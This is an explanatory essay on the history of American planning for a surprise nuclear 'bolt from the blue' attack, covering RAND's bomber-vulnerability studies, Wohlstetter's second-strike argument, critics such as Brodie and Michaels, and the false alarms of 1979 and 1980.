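# Planning for a nuclear "bolt from the blue" and its critics

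## What is a bolt from the blue, and why did American strategists plan around it?

A "bolt from the blue" is a surprise nuclear attack launched in peacetime, with no crisis beforehand. The attacker aims chiefly at the victim's nuclear bombers on their runways, missiles at their launch sites, and the command posts needed to order a reply. If the attack destroys enough of these targets, the victim cannot retaliate. Strategists call any attack with that aim a disarming first strike.

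For decades American planners treated the bolt from the blue as the attack their forces had to be able to survive. It shaped American force posture, meaning the number, type, basing and readiness of the country's weapons. The idea outlived the Cold War. According to War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue*, the Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review was the first to acknowledge the scenario publicly. Critics argued all along that nuclear war was far more likely to grow out of a crisis, and that some preparations for a surprise attack made crises more dangerous.

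Much of the planners' reasoning came from the RAND Corporation, a research organization in Santa Monica whose main client was the Air Force, and in particular from Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician who joined in 1951.

### Other roads to nuclear war

A 1985 Harvard book on avoiding nuclear war listed surprise attack and preemption, accident, escalation and "catalytic" war as the main paths, by the account in Kirkus Reviews' notice of *Hawks, Doves and Owls*. Surprise attack and preemption need pulling apart, because the whole dispute turns on the difference, and preventive attack belongs on the list too. Besides the bolt from the blue, then, there are five:

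- Preemption: a government strikes first because it believes that the enemy is about to strike. The belief may be wrong.
- Preventive attack: a government strikes now to avoid a worse position later, though it thinks no enemy attack is imminent.
- Escalation: a conventional war grows until someone uses nuclear weapons. If it grows beyond what either side intended, through alerts, misreadings or military operations, the escalation is inadvertent.
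- Accident: equipment fails, or somebody launches without authority.
- Catalytic war: a third party draws two nuclear powers into fighting each other.

Some of these labels describe a motive and others a circumstance, so they can overlap. A preventive attack is a bolt from the blue if the rival suspects nothing, but not if it follows months of open threats. Accident and preemption can also overlap. According to Peace Magazine's review of *Hawks, Doves And Owls*, Paul Bracken's chapter in that Harvard book distinguishes a "pure" accident from a panicked strike by leaders who misread the other side during a crisis. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, by Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, divides the subject further, into 14 scenarios. It sorts them partly by whether a state means to strike first and whether a conventional war or a crisis short of war comes before the attack.

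### Warning, and striking second

A defender may get two kinds of warning. Strategic warning means signs, days or weeks ahead, that an attack may be coming. Throughout the Cold War, American commanders and intelligence agencies looked for signs that Soviet leaders were readying their nuclear forces (National Security Archive, 2019). Tactical warning means detecting an attack that the enemy has already launched, usually by radar. It might give hours of notice against bombers. *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (Wohlstetter and Hoffman, 1954) predicted that radars near the targets would give at most three minutes' notice of ballistic missiles, which "would barely permit even prayer". Launch on warning means firing one's own missiles on tactical warning, before the incoming warheads arrive.

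Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after absorbing a first strike. Having many weapons does not guarantee it. A thousand bombers parked in the open may be nearly useless for retaliation, even though they could start a war with devastating force. Zarate and Sokolski (2009), in *Nuclear Heuristics*, a collection of papers by Wohlstetter and his wife Roberta, credit his RAND team with coining the terms "first strike" and "second strike".

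When both sides can strike first but neither can strike second, each has a terrible incentive. Albert Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, compared the situation to a gun duel in a Western, where the man who draws first walks away and the other man dies. Crisis stability is the opposite condition: neither side gains by striking first during a confrontation. Wohlstetter and Hoffman had already warned in 1954 that a fragile American bomber force would make both governments "trigger happy", since shooting first would be the only defense either of them had. The idea has lasted. Bell and Macdonald (2019) sort nuclear crises by two variables, and one is the incentive to use nuclear weapons first. (The other is how far leaders can control escalation.)

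### What 1941 taught

Surprise attacks brought both superpowers into the Second World War. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, and Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor that December. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers, begins with these attacks in explaining why Washington and Moscow stayed wary of a bolt from the blue.

RAND's analysts concluded from Pearl Harbor that a government can rationally accept bad odds if waiting looks worse. On November 26, 1941, a U.S. Army staff conference considered whether Japan would "soon cut loose" and thought it improbable, because the hazards for Japan would be too great. Japanese planners had been arguing since April over whether the odds of a successful attack were 60 to 40 or 40 to 60. Most leaned toward the worse figure, and Japan went ahead anyway. Admiral Osami Nagano, chief of Japan's naval general staff, had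 likened the choice to dangerous surgery on a patient who would otherwise waste away. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), a secret report usually known as R-290, uses the episode to argue against assuming that the Soviet Union would never take a large risk.

Roberta Wohlstetter, who also worked at RAND, spent years studying the intelligence record of the attack on Pearl Harbor. She found that Washington had many relevant signals, but they were buried under many more irrelevant ones, and much of the evidence at the time supported the wrong readings. In her 1962 book, which Zarate and Sokolski quote at length, she concluded that the United States might get strategic warning but had to design its defenses to work without it.

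Pearl Harbor is an imperfect example of a bolt from the blue, because American officers were already discussing when Japan would move. It still shows that warning signs which look obvious afterward may be useless beforehand, with or without a crisis.

### The bomber bases

In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND how the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which flew the nuclear bombers, should base itself overseas. Wohlstetter at first thought this was a routine logistics problem. In a war or crisis, the existing plan would have moved the bombers from about 30 bases in the United States to about 70 installations abroad. Being close to the Soviet Union saved fuel, but it also put the bombers within reach of far more Soviet aircraft, with far less warning. The team's 1953 report recommended keeping the bombers at home and using foreign bases mainly for refueling, and the Air Force accepted the main conclusion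 by the end of the year. Persuading people took time, and Wohlstetter later counted more than 90 briefings.

The studies showed that as few as 30 bombs of 40 kilotons each could destroy the force, at a time when American intelligence expected the Soviets to have 400 bombs, many of them much larger. That comparison comes from a 1968 letter by Wohlstetter, reprinted by Zarate and Sokolski, and it calls for some caution because he was describing his own success. But the letter also describes months of review by Air Force officers who did not want to believe the result.

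Wohlstetter thought nobody had seen the bombers' vulnerability because nearly everyone since Hiroshima had thought of the bomb as a weapon against cities. If an enemy bombs only cities, the bombers survive and can retaliate. The economist Jacob Viner asked in 1945 what difference it would make which country lost its cities at nine in the morning and which at noon. The chemist Irving Langmuir thought an attack could prevent retaliation only if the attacker had some 300,000 bombs, enough to flatten every square mile of the United States, including the airfields. Air defense reflected the same assumption. The radars covered the industrial Northeast, while most SAC bases were in the South and West, where the flying weather was better.

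Missiles increased the threat. Wohlstetter and Hoffman calculated that about 150 Soviet missiles could destroy over 80 percent of SAC's bombers, with at least 95 percent confidence. Such an attack would use less than a third of the bombs that intelligence analysts expected the Soviets to own in 1960.

R-290 then tested the force planned for 1961 against many attacks worked out on maps. One deliberately favored the defense. In this scenario, some 500 Soviet heavy bombers fly the obvious northern routes and cross the Distant Early Warning line, a chain of radars across the far north, on average more than four hours before they reach their targets. American defenses shoot down most of them, but about 120 still drop their bombs, and only 12 percent of SAC's aircraft take off ready to fight. Many others escape, but they are scattered and short of crews, fuel or working equipment, and a second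 Soviet raid may be on its way.

A sensible attacker would avoid the radar line. RAND's analysts showed that a Soviet bomber, refueled once, could fly around it, reach Omaha by way of Mexico, and return home with more than 2,000 nautical miles of range to spare. Official war games had missed this because they assumed a fixed amount of warning and never allowed the enemy side to try to reduce it.

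The report proposed some fifty remedies, including more radar to the south, faster takeoffs, shelters, spare airfields, and better communications. It estimated that they would cost about 5 percent of planned spending on SAC and its defense. Buying more bombers would not solve the problem, because the remnants of a larger unprotected force would still be close to powerless. The analysts were assessing what the Soviets could do, and they wrote that they did not think an attack was imminent.

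### The argument of "The Delicate Balance of Terror"

Wohlstetter's 1958 essay brought this reasoning from classified work to the public, and *Foreign Affairs* published a version in January 1959. He argued against the comfortable belief, popularly illustrated by two scorpions in a bottle, that general war was more or less obsolete once both sides had hydrogen bombs.

Wohlstetter first distinguished the weapons a country owns from those that would survive an attack. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that if the Russians had ten thousand warheads and missiles, and the Americans had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, aggression would still be folly. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere had assumed, without saying so, that the ten bombs would reach their targets. Even if the bombers were spread over ten sites, each in a shelter that could withstand anything short of being in the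 bomb crater, the chance of any one surviving so large an attack would be about one in a million.

Second, Wohlstetter asked who had chosen the form of the imagined attack. Western writers tended to picture Soviet bombers coming over the Arctic in large numbers, straight through the warning radars, perhaps after days of visible troop movements. He called these "Western-preferred-Soviet strategies", which a Soviet planner would rank near the bottom of the list.

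Wohlstetter then described six hurdles that a force must clear in succession to strike second, and went through the weapons of the day to show that none cleared them all comfortably. The main weapons he considered were SAC's bombers; Minuteman, a land-based missile then in development; and Polaris, a submarine-launched missile.

| Hurdle | What must go right | Where Wohlstetter saw trouble |
|---|---|---|
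| 1. Peacetime | The force runs safely for years, within budget, despite false alarms and accidents | Widely scattered and mobile weapons loosen central control; keeping many armed bombers aloft costs a great deal |
| 2. Survival | Enough weapons outlast the enemy's attack | Bombers on ground alert do well against bombers, worse against long-range missiles, and badly against missiles from the sea |
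| 3. Decision | Leaders decide to retaliate and the order gets through | Polaris and airborne bombers depend on long-distance links that an enemy can jam, and on communication centers that he can destroy |
| 4. Reach | The weapons arrive with enough fuel | Most bombers of the early 1960s need tankers or foreign bases |
| 5. Active defenses | They get past fighters and defensive missiles | Minuteman and Polaris are small and carry few decoys |
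| 6. Passive defenses | They destroy the target despite shelters or evacuation | Small, inaccurate warheads do poorly against shelters |

The last row mattered more than it may seem to, because shelters could greatly increase the number of weapons needed. Wohlstetter estimated that five half-megaton weapons could destroy half the population of an unsheltered city of 900,000. Good blast shelters would raise the number to about 60, and deep rock shelters to more than a thousand.

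Wohlstetter argued that the United States could not get past the second hurdle just by buying more squadrons and bases, because a squadron cost far more than the missiles needed to destroy it. A squadron of heavy bombers, with its tankers and equipment, cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, while an enemy missile that might destroy it, if it stood unprotected, cost perhaps sixteen million. That ratio is about 31 to 1. Wohlstetter cut it to "some ten for one or better" to allow for missiles that fail or miss, which implies about three missiles per squadron. These figures were uncertain, and he complained in the same essay that the estimated cost of one missile had risen more than fifty-fold in eight years. But his conclusion allows for a good deal of error. If Soviet missiles had cost three times as much as he thought, the attacker would still have spent about one dollar for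 every three dollars' worth of bombers and equipment destroyed.

For Wohlstetter, deterrence depended on how the Soviets compared the risks of their options. A vulnerable American force made a surprise attack less risky for them, even if they did not want a war.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers but the usual method for estimating how many missiles would survive an attack. A country has 100 missiles at fixed sites. The enemy aims two warheads at each missile, and every warhead has a 0.7 chance of destroying its target, independently of the others. A missile survives only if both warheads fail, so its chance of surviving is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. On average, 9 of the 100 missiles survive.

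The calculation assumes that the two warheads aimed at a site succeed or fail independently. If they always succeeded or failed together because of some shared flaw in guidance, 30 missiles would survive.

The 0.7 is not a constant of nature either. Wohlstetter and Hoffman used a standard formula for it:

kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²)

R is the distance within which the explosion destroys the target, and C is the radius of the circle around the aim point in which half the warheads land. For a 500-kiloton warhead aimed at an unsheltered bomber with a C of three nautical miles, R and C are about equal and the kill probability is roughly one half. RAND pressed hard for concrete shelters because even a moderately hard one cut R by a factor of nearly five, for which the formula gives a kill probability of less than 3 percent.

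The squared term makes the invented example very sensitive to changes in R and C. Suppose accuracy alone accounts for the 0.7. If the defender halves R by building harder sites, about 55 missiles survive the same attack instead of 9. If the attacker then halves C, the number falls back to 9. Halving C against the original sites would have left practically no missiles. Wohlstetter expected each side to keep offsetting the other's improvements, and said that no solution would last for long.

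If four submarines are also at sea with 16 missiles each, and the enemy cannot find them, those 64 missiles survive any attack on land, and the number of surviving missiles rises from 9 to 73. Doubling the attack on the fixed sites, from 200 warheads to 400, reduces that number only to about 65. Greater accuracy doesn't help against submarines the attacker can't locate. The attacker would have to hunt down nearly all of them at once.

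Survival is only the second hurdle. If 80 percent of the missiles that reach each of the remaining four hurdles get past it, about 30 of the 73 do their job, and fewer than 4 of the original 9. Submarines may well fall below 80 percent at the third hurdle, since a crew that never receives the order does not deter an enemy who knows this.

### Why design for the hardest case

A planner could accept all of this and still ask why the standard should be an attack with no warning, when some warning seemed likely. RAND had a good answer with several parts.

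The enemy controls how much warning his victim gets. Soviet commanders could tighten security, or make long-range training flights so routine that a real attack looked like another exercise. RAND judged that intelligence could never give a more definite answer than "Perhaps" when asked whether the Soviets were about to attack, and no president could start a world war on that basis. A president could order an alert, but alerts wore out crews and cut into training, so they could not be ordered at every ambiguous sign. Warning from secret sources also does nothing to deter an attack, because an enemy who does not know that his victim will be ready has no reason to hold back. A force that can survive a surprise attack avoids all of these problems, and can still use any warning it gets.

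R-290 rejected the obvious alternative, striking first, on practical grounds. American decisions of that size took time and wide consultation, which would risk revealing the plan. Even a preventive war would need a protected SAC to keep the enemy from attacking during the preparations.

Planners also could not dismiss the attack as improbable, because its probability depended partly on the forces they were designing. If the Strategic Air Command was large but unprotected, the Soviets could win a war only by striking first, and the temptation to do so would grow with every crisis. Protecting the force would reduce that temptation, so the fact that no attack came does not show that the protection was wasted.

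Protection also seemed likely to calm both sides. A government that knows its forces can survive an attack can wait to find out whether the first alarming radar report is true before acting on it. RAND's analysts called the possibility of protecting the American force "the most important element of stability" in the military situation. Protection also seemed like good value at about 5 percent of the budget.

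The strongest argument for planning around a bolt from the blue requires that the attack be feasible, that the defenses be affordable, and that a force built to survive it also be a good force to have in every easier situation. Planners call these easier situations "lesser included cases" because preparing for the harder one is supposed to cover them. The argument does not require believing that the Soviets were planning such an attack.

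That last requirement is the weakest. Wohlstetter conceded that some of the remedies, such as greater alertness and wider dispersal, raised the risk of accidental war. His studies had also begun by finding the same kind of mistake in other planners' work. Those planners had prepared for an enormous raid on American cities and assumed that a force ready for that was ready for anything smaller. A small, quiet raid on the bomber bases was a different problem, which their preparations did not cover. Zarate and Sokolski report that Wohlstetter called such contingencies "lesser excluded cases".

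## How likely is a nuclear attack without a crisis?

Many well-informed people thought the planners were guarding against something that would never happen. George Kennan, the diplomat behind the American policy of containing the Soviet Union, regarded the concern about surprise attack as "simply obsessive", in Wohlstetter's paraphrase of a 1958 article in *Harper's*. Wohlstetter cited the article as an example of Western complacency.

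In his 1978 article *The Development of Nuclear Strategy*, Bernard Brodie called an attack without a crisis one of the "worst-case fantasies" that planners have to start from. He thought it almost certain never to happen, and therefore "not a possibility worth spending much money on". Brodie, who had worked at RAND, still accepted the need for second-strike capability. He had written as early as 1946 that American security depended first of all on being able to retaliate after an attack.

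Brodie pointed out that no such attack had happened in modern times, and he expected that some political warning would always be available. He also thought that people shrink from enormous risks and from acts that everyone detests, and that the motives Wohlstetter had suggested were far too weak to overcome this. The United States also had more than a thousand long-range missiles in silos, 41 missile submarines and hundreds of bombers, and an attacker would have needed great confidence that it could destroy most of them in a single strike.

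That last reason is a little awkward for him, because many of those missiles had been put underground or underwater out of worry about surprise attack. It is easier to call further spending wasteful once the silos and submarines exist. His claims about history and motive do not have this problem.

### The argument from precedent

In *Surprise Attack*, Richard Betts (1982) studied the German attacks of 1940 and 1941, Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli wars. He concluded that intelligence services had usually given warning but political leaders had not believed it. Stalin had abundant evidence of German plans, but he thought he could prevent an attack by avoiding defensive measures that might look provocative.

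These precedents largely support Brodie, since every country attacked had some reason to expect trouble. But how well they support him depends on what counts as a crisis. North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 grew out of a long hostility more than an acute confrontation. If long hostility counts as political warning, then the United States had political warning every day for forty years, and it was useless for deciding when to put bombers on alert. If only an acute confrontation counts, the precedents fit Brodie's argument less well than he suggested.

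Eli Zeira, who headed Israeli military intelligence when Egypt and Syria surprised it in 1973, later used a story about two parrots to explain the difficulty of predicting an attack. A red parrot predicts war every day, and a blue parrot predicts that there will be no war. The blue parrot is right for thousands of days in a row, and Zeira asked which one you would believe. INSS (2024), an Israeli research institute, retells the story in a discussion of why surprise attacks succeed. Like the blue parrot's record, Brodie's argument from precedent is a good reason to think that war is unlikely tomorrow, but it does little to justify being unready for it.

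Betts's cases show that attackers tend to leave signs, which counts against a bolt from the blue. But they also show that a victim can see the signs, be in the middle of a crisis, and still have its aircraft parked in rows. RAND's planners wanted a force that could survive an attack while unready, and an attack during a mishandled crisis would test that as well as an attack without a crisis. So one can accept Brodie's view of the odds and still want much of what RAND asked for.

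The nuclear crises are more reassuring than the example of 1941, when Stalin held back from fully alerting his forces for fear of provoking Germany. American leaders raised the alert level of their forces in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and again during the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. But these are only two cases, and in both Washington used the alert partly as a signal to Moscow. A president anxious to avoid provocation might have waited.

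Another objection to the argument from precedent is that the precedents are out of date. The strategist Colin Gray observed that advances in technology seemed to have greatly improved the chance of decisive results from an attack with little or no warning. An army preparing to invade has to assemble near a border, where people can see it, whereas a missile in its silo looks much the same on the day of an attack as on any other day. This is a fair point about opportunity, but it doesn't show that anyone would have a motive to attack, and the same technology gave the victim new ways to retaliate.

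### The unfamiliar and the improbable

The best-known reply to people who found surprise attack hard to imagine comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor (quoted on the business blog SKMurphy, 2018). Schelling wrote that planners tend "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". A possibility that nobody has examined looks strange, so people think it improbable and see no need to examine it. He added that "a fine deterrent can make a superb target". The fleet at Pearl Harbor was there to discourage Japan, but Japan would have called off the attack if the fleet had been elsewhere.

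This was sound advice, but it is an odd fit for the bolt from the blue. Schelling described Pearl Harbor as a failure to predict the enemy's next move *in a crisis*. He thought few governments had ever been more expectant, but Washington expected the wrong thing. In the same foreword he warned against "a routine obsession with a few dangers that may be familiar rather than likely". In 1962, when the book came out, a surprise missile attack could still seem unfamiliar. By the time Brodie was writing, American strategists had been discussing it for two decades and it was about the most familiar danger they had, so Schelling's warning had become at least as useful to the critics as to the planners.

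### What the Soviets expected

If Soviet leaders had been planning a surprise attack, or had seriously expected one, their forces should have shown some sign of it. The 1985 Harvard book *Hawks, Doves, and Owls* examined this evidence, and The New York Review of Books summarized its chapters in some detail.

Stephen Meyer, a specialist on the Soviet military who advised the CIA and the Defense Department, found that Soviet nuclear forces were on lower alert than American ones. Only the land-based intercontinental missiles were ready from day to day. No strategic bombers were on alert, and only a fairly small fraction of the submarine missiles would have been available for retaliation after a surprise attack. Meyer reported that Soviet leaders nonetheless feared a bolt from the blue, but believed that in practice nuclear war would grow out of a major crisis or a conventional war. Most of their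 armed forces could not have gone to war immediately.

The low alert levels are good evidence of what Soviet leaders expected, but weaker evidence of what they might do. A government that thought it might be attacked at any time would hardly have left all its bombers unready. But the missiles that did stand ready were the ones best suited to a disarming first strike, and by Brodie's figures about two-thirds of Soviet strategic warheads were on missiles of that kind. On the other hand, a Soviet attack that left the bombers and most of the submarines unready would have exposed them to retaliation by surviving American forces, while readying them first would have risked warning the United States.

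In *Surprise Attack and Preemption*, his chapter of the same book, Betts (1985) thought a preventive attack by either side very unlikely because it might well be suicidal. He found preemption a little easier to imagine, but could picture the United States attempting it only at a time of high tension, when world politics was moving decisively in Moscow's favor and hitting Soviet missile silos offered some prospect of limiting the retaliation. Even then, American leaders would have to be certain that nuclear war was coming anyway, and Betts found it hard to imagine a group of officials coolly reaching that conclusion.

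After the Cold War, the retired general Adrian Danilevich, who had advised the Soviet General Staff on doctrine, told American interviewers that there had been "mountains of plans" for a first strike in theory, but that the political leadership had never considered one in practice, even during the Cuban missile crisis. A retired general has obvious reasons to describe his own side as cautious, but his account agrees with the alert levels, which don't depend on anyone's memory.

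### Counting the incidents

A different approach is to collect the occasions on which nuclear war seemed possible and see how each began. Baum and colleagues, at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, listed 60 of them, counting the one actual nuclear war, in 1945. Grouped by path, they look like this:

| Path toward nuclear war | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional escalation of a war fought directly by a nuclear state | 11 | Soviet-Chinese border fighting, 1969 |
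| Intentional escalation of a proxy war | 9 | Korean War, 1950–51 |
| Intentional escalation of a crisis short of war | 9 | Berlin, 1961 |
| Inadvertent escalation of a war or crisis | 5 | Soviet submarine B-59 near Cuba, 1962 |
| Nuclear accident, theft or terrorism | 11 | Bombs dropped in a bomber crash at Goldsboro, North Carolina, 1961 |
| False alarm | 15 | Norwegian research rocket, 1995 |

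War or crisis accounts for 34 of the 60 cases on the list, and the bolt from the blue accounts for none. The zero is weak evidence that such an attack is unlikely, because the model has no path for a deliberate attack without a war or crisis, though it allows for missing paths to be added. Plans for a surprise attack would also be harder to find than an event such as a blockade, which is visible to everyone, because a proposal that a leader rejects in private may leave only a memorandum in a closed archive.

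Baum and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the list. It is not comprehensive, leans toward American cases because American records are more open, and gives no probabilities. The incidents also vary widely in seriousness. One entry concerns the Islamic State's attempt to buy "red mercury", a nuclear material that does not exist. In another, Dick Cheney, then secretary of defense, ordered a study of nuclear options against the Iraqi army out of what he called curiosity.

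Nor does the absence of an actual attack tell us as much as one might hope. Baum and colleagues give the standard formula for the chance of at least one event in *t* years, if events happen at a constant average rate of λ a year:

probability = 1 − e^(−λt)

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of a Soviet bolt from the blue was a constant 1 percent a year. Over the 42 years between the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 and the end of the Soviet Union in 1991, there would have been about a 34 percent chance of at least one attack and a 66 percent chance of none. Even at 5 percent a year, the chance of no attack would have been about 12 percent. A planner who put the risk at 1 percent a year would therefore have had little reason to change his estimate by the end of the Cold War.

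The same arithmetic applies to nuclear war that grows out of a crisis, since that hasn't happened either. The two differ in how often people took steps toward them. In 1969, while Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on their border, the Soviet government told its embassy in Washington to find out how the Americans would react to a nuclear attack on China. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, American officials drew up a detailed plan to attack 1,077 targets and destroy the Soviet Union's ability to strike back, and President Kennedy considered a first strike. These are about the closest cases on the list to a government weighing a disarming attack on a nuclear rival, and both arose from a confrontation already under way.

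By the late 1980s this had become a common view among specialists. Charles Hermann, in *Crisis Stability in Soviet-American Strategic Relations*, wrote that superpower war appeared far more likely to come from a crisis than from a surprise attack. He also explained why forces that deter well in peacetime may deter less well in a crisis. Leaders may discover that their forces are weaker than they had supposed, they may read the other side's precautions as preparations to attack, and tired people under stress make worse decisions. Any of these could persuade a government that war was coming whatever it did. In peacetime, a government has a much better alternative to striking first, because it can expect peace to continue if it does nothing.

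### Why would anyone give the order?

Michaels (2024), in *Politically unthinkable*, argues that the debate about a Soviet first strike hardly discussed the most important question, which was why anyone in Moscow would want to launch one. The people who wrote the scenarios worked out in great detail how Soviet missiles could destroy American ones, but they assumed the decision to attack had already been made.

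When they did mention a motive, it was usually vague or extravagant. In one version, which Michaels takes from a later account of defense official Paul Nitze's views, the Soviets would destroy America's land-based missiles and then tell Washington to leave Europe or lose its cities. In a 1975 paper, the physicist Edward Teller described them demanding that the Americans accept a Russian version of the Monroe Doctrine and keep to their own hemisphere. A 1982 draft briefing for President Reagan discussed such an attack while acknowledging that there was no way to predict how it might come about.

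Michaels proposes that a believable scenario should answer four questions. What would the attacker gain that it could not get more safely in another way? What has changed to make a government use nuclear weapons, when governments have declined to use them in every war and crisis since 1945? Who makes the decision, and how? What does the attacker expect the world to look like afterward? He finds no version of the Soviet first strike that answers these questions well.

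Wohlstetter had briefly answered the first two. Soviet leaders, he wrote, might someday face disastrous defeat in a war on their periphery, a revolt in Eastern Europe that threatened to spread to Russia, or what they took to be an imminent American attack. Striking first by surprise could then look like "the smaller risk". He answered the objection that a nuclear war would also destroy the attacker by pointing out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing more than 20 million people in the Second World War. If its leaders chose well and the Americans chose badly, the Soviets might expect to lose considerably fewer.

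This argument is much better than the claim that the Soviets would attack whenever they could, and Brodie's point about human inhibitions does not refute it, because desperate governments do take terrible risks. But all of Wohlstetter's examples, such as a Soviet Union facing defeat or revolt, are crises. American intelligence could hardly miss a revolt, though the hour of the attack might still be a surprise. The argument therefore supports having forces that can survive a surprise attack, but gives very little support to the idea that the attack would come during a calm.

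Michaels also asks how attacking the United States would have helped save a crumbling Soviet bloc. The events of 1989 to 1991 were close to a test, since Moscow lost its Eastern European allies and then the Soviet Union itself, and used no nuclear weapons. Wohlstetter could have replied that the Americans had thousands of protected weapons by then, so a first strike was not the smaller risk. He would have been right, which makes the Soviet collapse weaker evidence than it seems of what a desperate government would do against a vulnerable opponent.

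Advocates of the first-strike scenario in the 1970s cited Soviet civil defense to explain how Moscow could accept the retaliation. An American government study in 1977 found that the Soviets could hold their deaths below 20 million if they had three days to evacuate their cities, and below 10 million if they had seven. But they could not have spent three days evacuating their cities in secret. As Michaels points out, the scenario depended on both surprise and evacuation, and Soviet leaders could have had only one of them. I can find no good way around this objection for a true bolt from the blue, and it would hold even if the attackers were indifferent to world opinion.

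Herman Kahn, another strategist who had worked at RAND, resisted the demand for plausible stories. He once told colleagues to write a scenario for the outbreak of the First World War, and they thought the result too implausible. Real wars often start in ways that a sensible analyst would have rejected. Michaels answers that policy has to rest on how governments have behaved, and that anyone who assumes an irrational attacker must also explain why buying more missiles would deter him. The second answer seems stronger to me, because the first relies on nuclear restraint since 1945, which might itself be a product of deterrence. Kahn's example also does little to help defenders of the bolt from the blue, because the war of 1914 followed a month-long crisis.

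If political realism makes a sudden attack look unlikely, as in Michaels's critique, it also makes escalation in a crisis look unlikely. When Schelling ran war games in which officials and experts played out a crisis over Berlin, he found it "extraordinarily difficult" to keep the crisis going because the players kept calming it down. But real crises have frightened real leaders. Kennedy told an aide that the odds of nuclear war over Cuba had been between one in three and even. His estimate is a poor measurement of the risk, but Michaels cites no leader who said anything similar about an ordinary week.

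Harold Brown, secretary of defense under President Carter, came to a similar view. He worried less about a bolt from the blue than about Soviet leaders miscalculating in "a situation of great tension". He found even a first strike under those conditions hard to believe, and he never felt that the United States would let the balance of forces shift far enough to make one plausible. But he thought the military had a professional duty to do the calculations.

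### The attack that never came

Brown's confidence rested on the balance of forces. The planners' oldest reply was that no attack had come because the forces were built to survive one. In 1983 a group of Harvard scholars judged a bolt from the blue very unlikely as long as no Soviet general could promise his superiors a probable victory or an acceptable level of damage. On that view, the probability was low partly because the United States had paid for forces that could survive an attack, and keeping it low would require continued spending.

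In *Bolts from the Blue, Monsters Under the Bed*, Timothy McDonnell (2017) asked why Americans stopped worrying about surprise attack after the Cold War. One possibility is that they realized no government would ever take such a gamble for such uncertain benefits. The other is that the danger was real and American strength prevented an attack, since Russia declined in the 1990s while the United States put more accurate missiles on submarines that were very hard to find. McDonnell thought it mattered a great deal which explanation was right, but wrote that the answer was unclear.

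Both explanations predict no attack, so another quiet decade does not help to choose between them. They differ about what would happen if one side's forces became vulnerable. The 1950s may not settle that question, even though RAND's studies had found that a modest attack could cripple the American bomber force. McDonnell notes that Wohlstetter had assumed the Soviets to be much more capable than they were, and if Moscow lacked the means for such an attack, its failure to attack is not evidence of whether it wanted to.

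The better test is the United States in 1961, when it had a far larger arsenal than the Soviet Union and officials who thought they knew how to destroy the Soviet force. This was the opportunity that RAND had feared giving Moscow. Kennedy considered a first strike only because of the Berlin crisis, and instead of ordering one, he had an official give a speech revealing how far ahead the United States was. This one decision cannot show what Soviet leaders would have done with the same advantage, but it gives some support to Brodie's doubt that opportunity alone would lead anyone to attack.

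## What did preparing for surprise do to nuclear forces and to crises?

The United States prepared for a surprise nuclear attack for decades, however unlikely it was. Some of the preparations made retaliation more certain and gave everyone more time to act. Others protected weapons by making people act faster, which increased the risk of a mistake.

Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, explained the difference between preventing surprise and surviving it. A government can install sensors that give a few minutes' notice, or it can build weapons that survive even if nobody sees the attack coming. The two compete for money and lead to different behavior when the sensors report an attack. A president whose missiles depend on warning must either launch, and perhaps start a war over a false alarm, or wait and perhaps lose the missiles. If the missiles will survive, the president can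 wait, which is why RAND had expected protection to calm both sides.

Keeping submarines at sea and withdrawing bombers from exposed foreign bases gave leaders more time to respond. Hardened silos did too, until missiles became accurate enough to destroy them. After that, the president could be sure of saving the missiles inside only by launching them on warning. Bombers on ground alert also needed warning, but they could be recalled after takeoff. Even so, Brodie noted that commanders had to avoid sending them off too early as well as too late.

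Under airborne alert, SAC kept some armed bombers in the air around the clock, so they did not need warning to survive a surprise attack. Schelling thought that although this might make accidents more likely, it might make accidental war less likely, because a country with part of its force safely in the air can wait for better information.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome* counts 25 accidents involving nuclear weapons and Air Force aircraft between 1950 and January 1968, though some happened on training or ferry flights. In the last, on 21 January 1968, a B-52 on airborne alert crashed on the sea ice near Thule, an American base in Greenland. The conventional explosives in its four hydrogen bombs went off without causing a nuclear explosion. One crewman died, and another drifted six miles on an ice floe before rescuers found him 21 hours later, according to *How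 a B-52 Crash in Greenland* (2026).

MiGFlug's *Thule 1968* says the bomber was also there to watch the base's missile-warning radar. McDonnell's *Prove It* (2018) points out that a nuclear explosion at Thule would have looked like the start of a Soviet surprise attack. A few days later, according to *The Broken Arrow Project*, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara ordered nuclear weapons off the airborne-alert planes. By then the United States had enough silos and submarines to do without them.

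### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), run jointly with Canada, collected warning data and passed it to SAC and the Pentagon. If something looked wrong, duty officers held a conference call. A more serious alarm led to a "threat assessment conference" with senior commanders, and a third kind of call would have brought in the president.

Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the system after a run of false alarms. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), they counted 3,703 routine conferences in eighteen months, plus another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four alarms reached the second level, and none reached the level that involves the president. The table shows those four and two related alarms.

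| Date | What the system reported | Cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | A submarine missile off Oregon | A falling rocket body | Threat assessment conference |
| 9 November 1979 | A mass attack | A test scenario entered the live system | Threat assessment conference; fighters and an emergency command plane took off |
| 15 March 1980 | Four submarine missiles, one on an apparently threatening course | A real Soviet training exercise | Threat assessment conference |
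| 28 May 1980 | 2,020 missiles at SAC and 9,000 at a backup command center, for seconds | Computer fault | Technical investigation |
| 3 June 1980 | 2 missiles, then 200, then 2,020 | The same fault | Threat assessment conference; bomber crews started engines; a command plane took off |
| 6 June 1980 | About 2,000 missiles | The same fault | Bomber crews started engines again |

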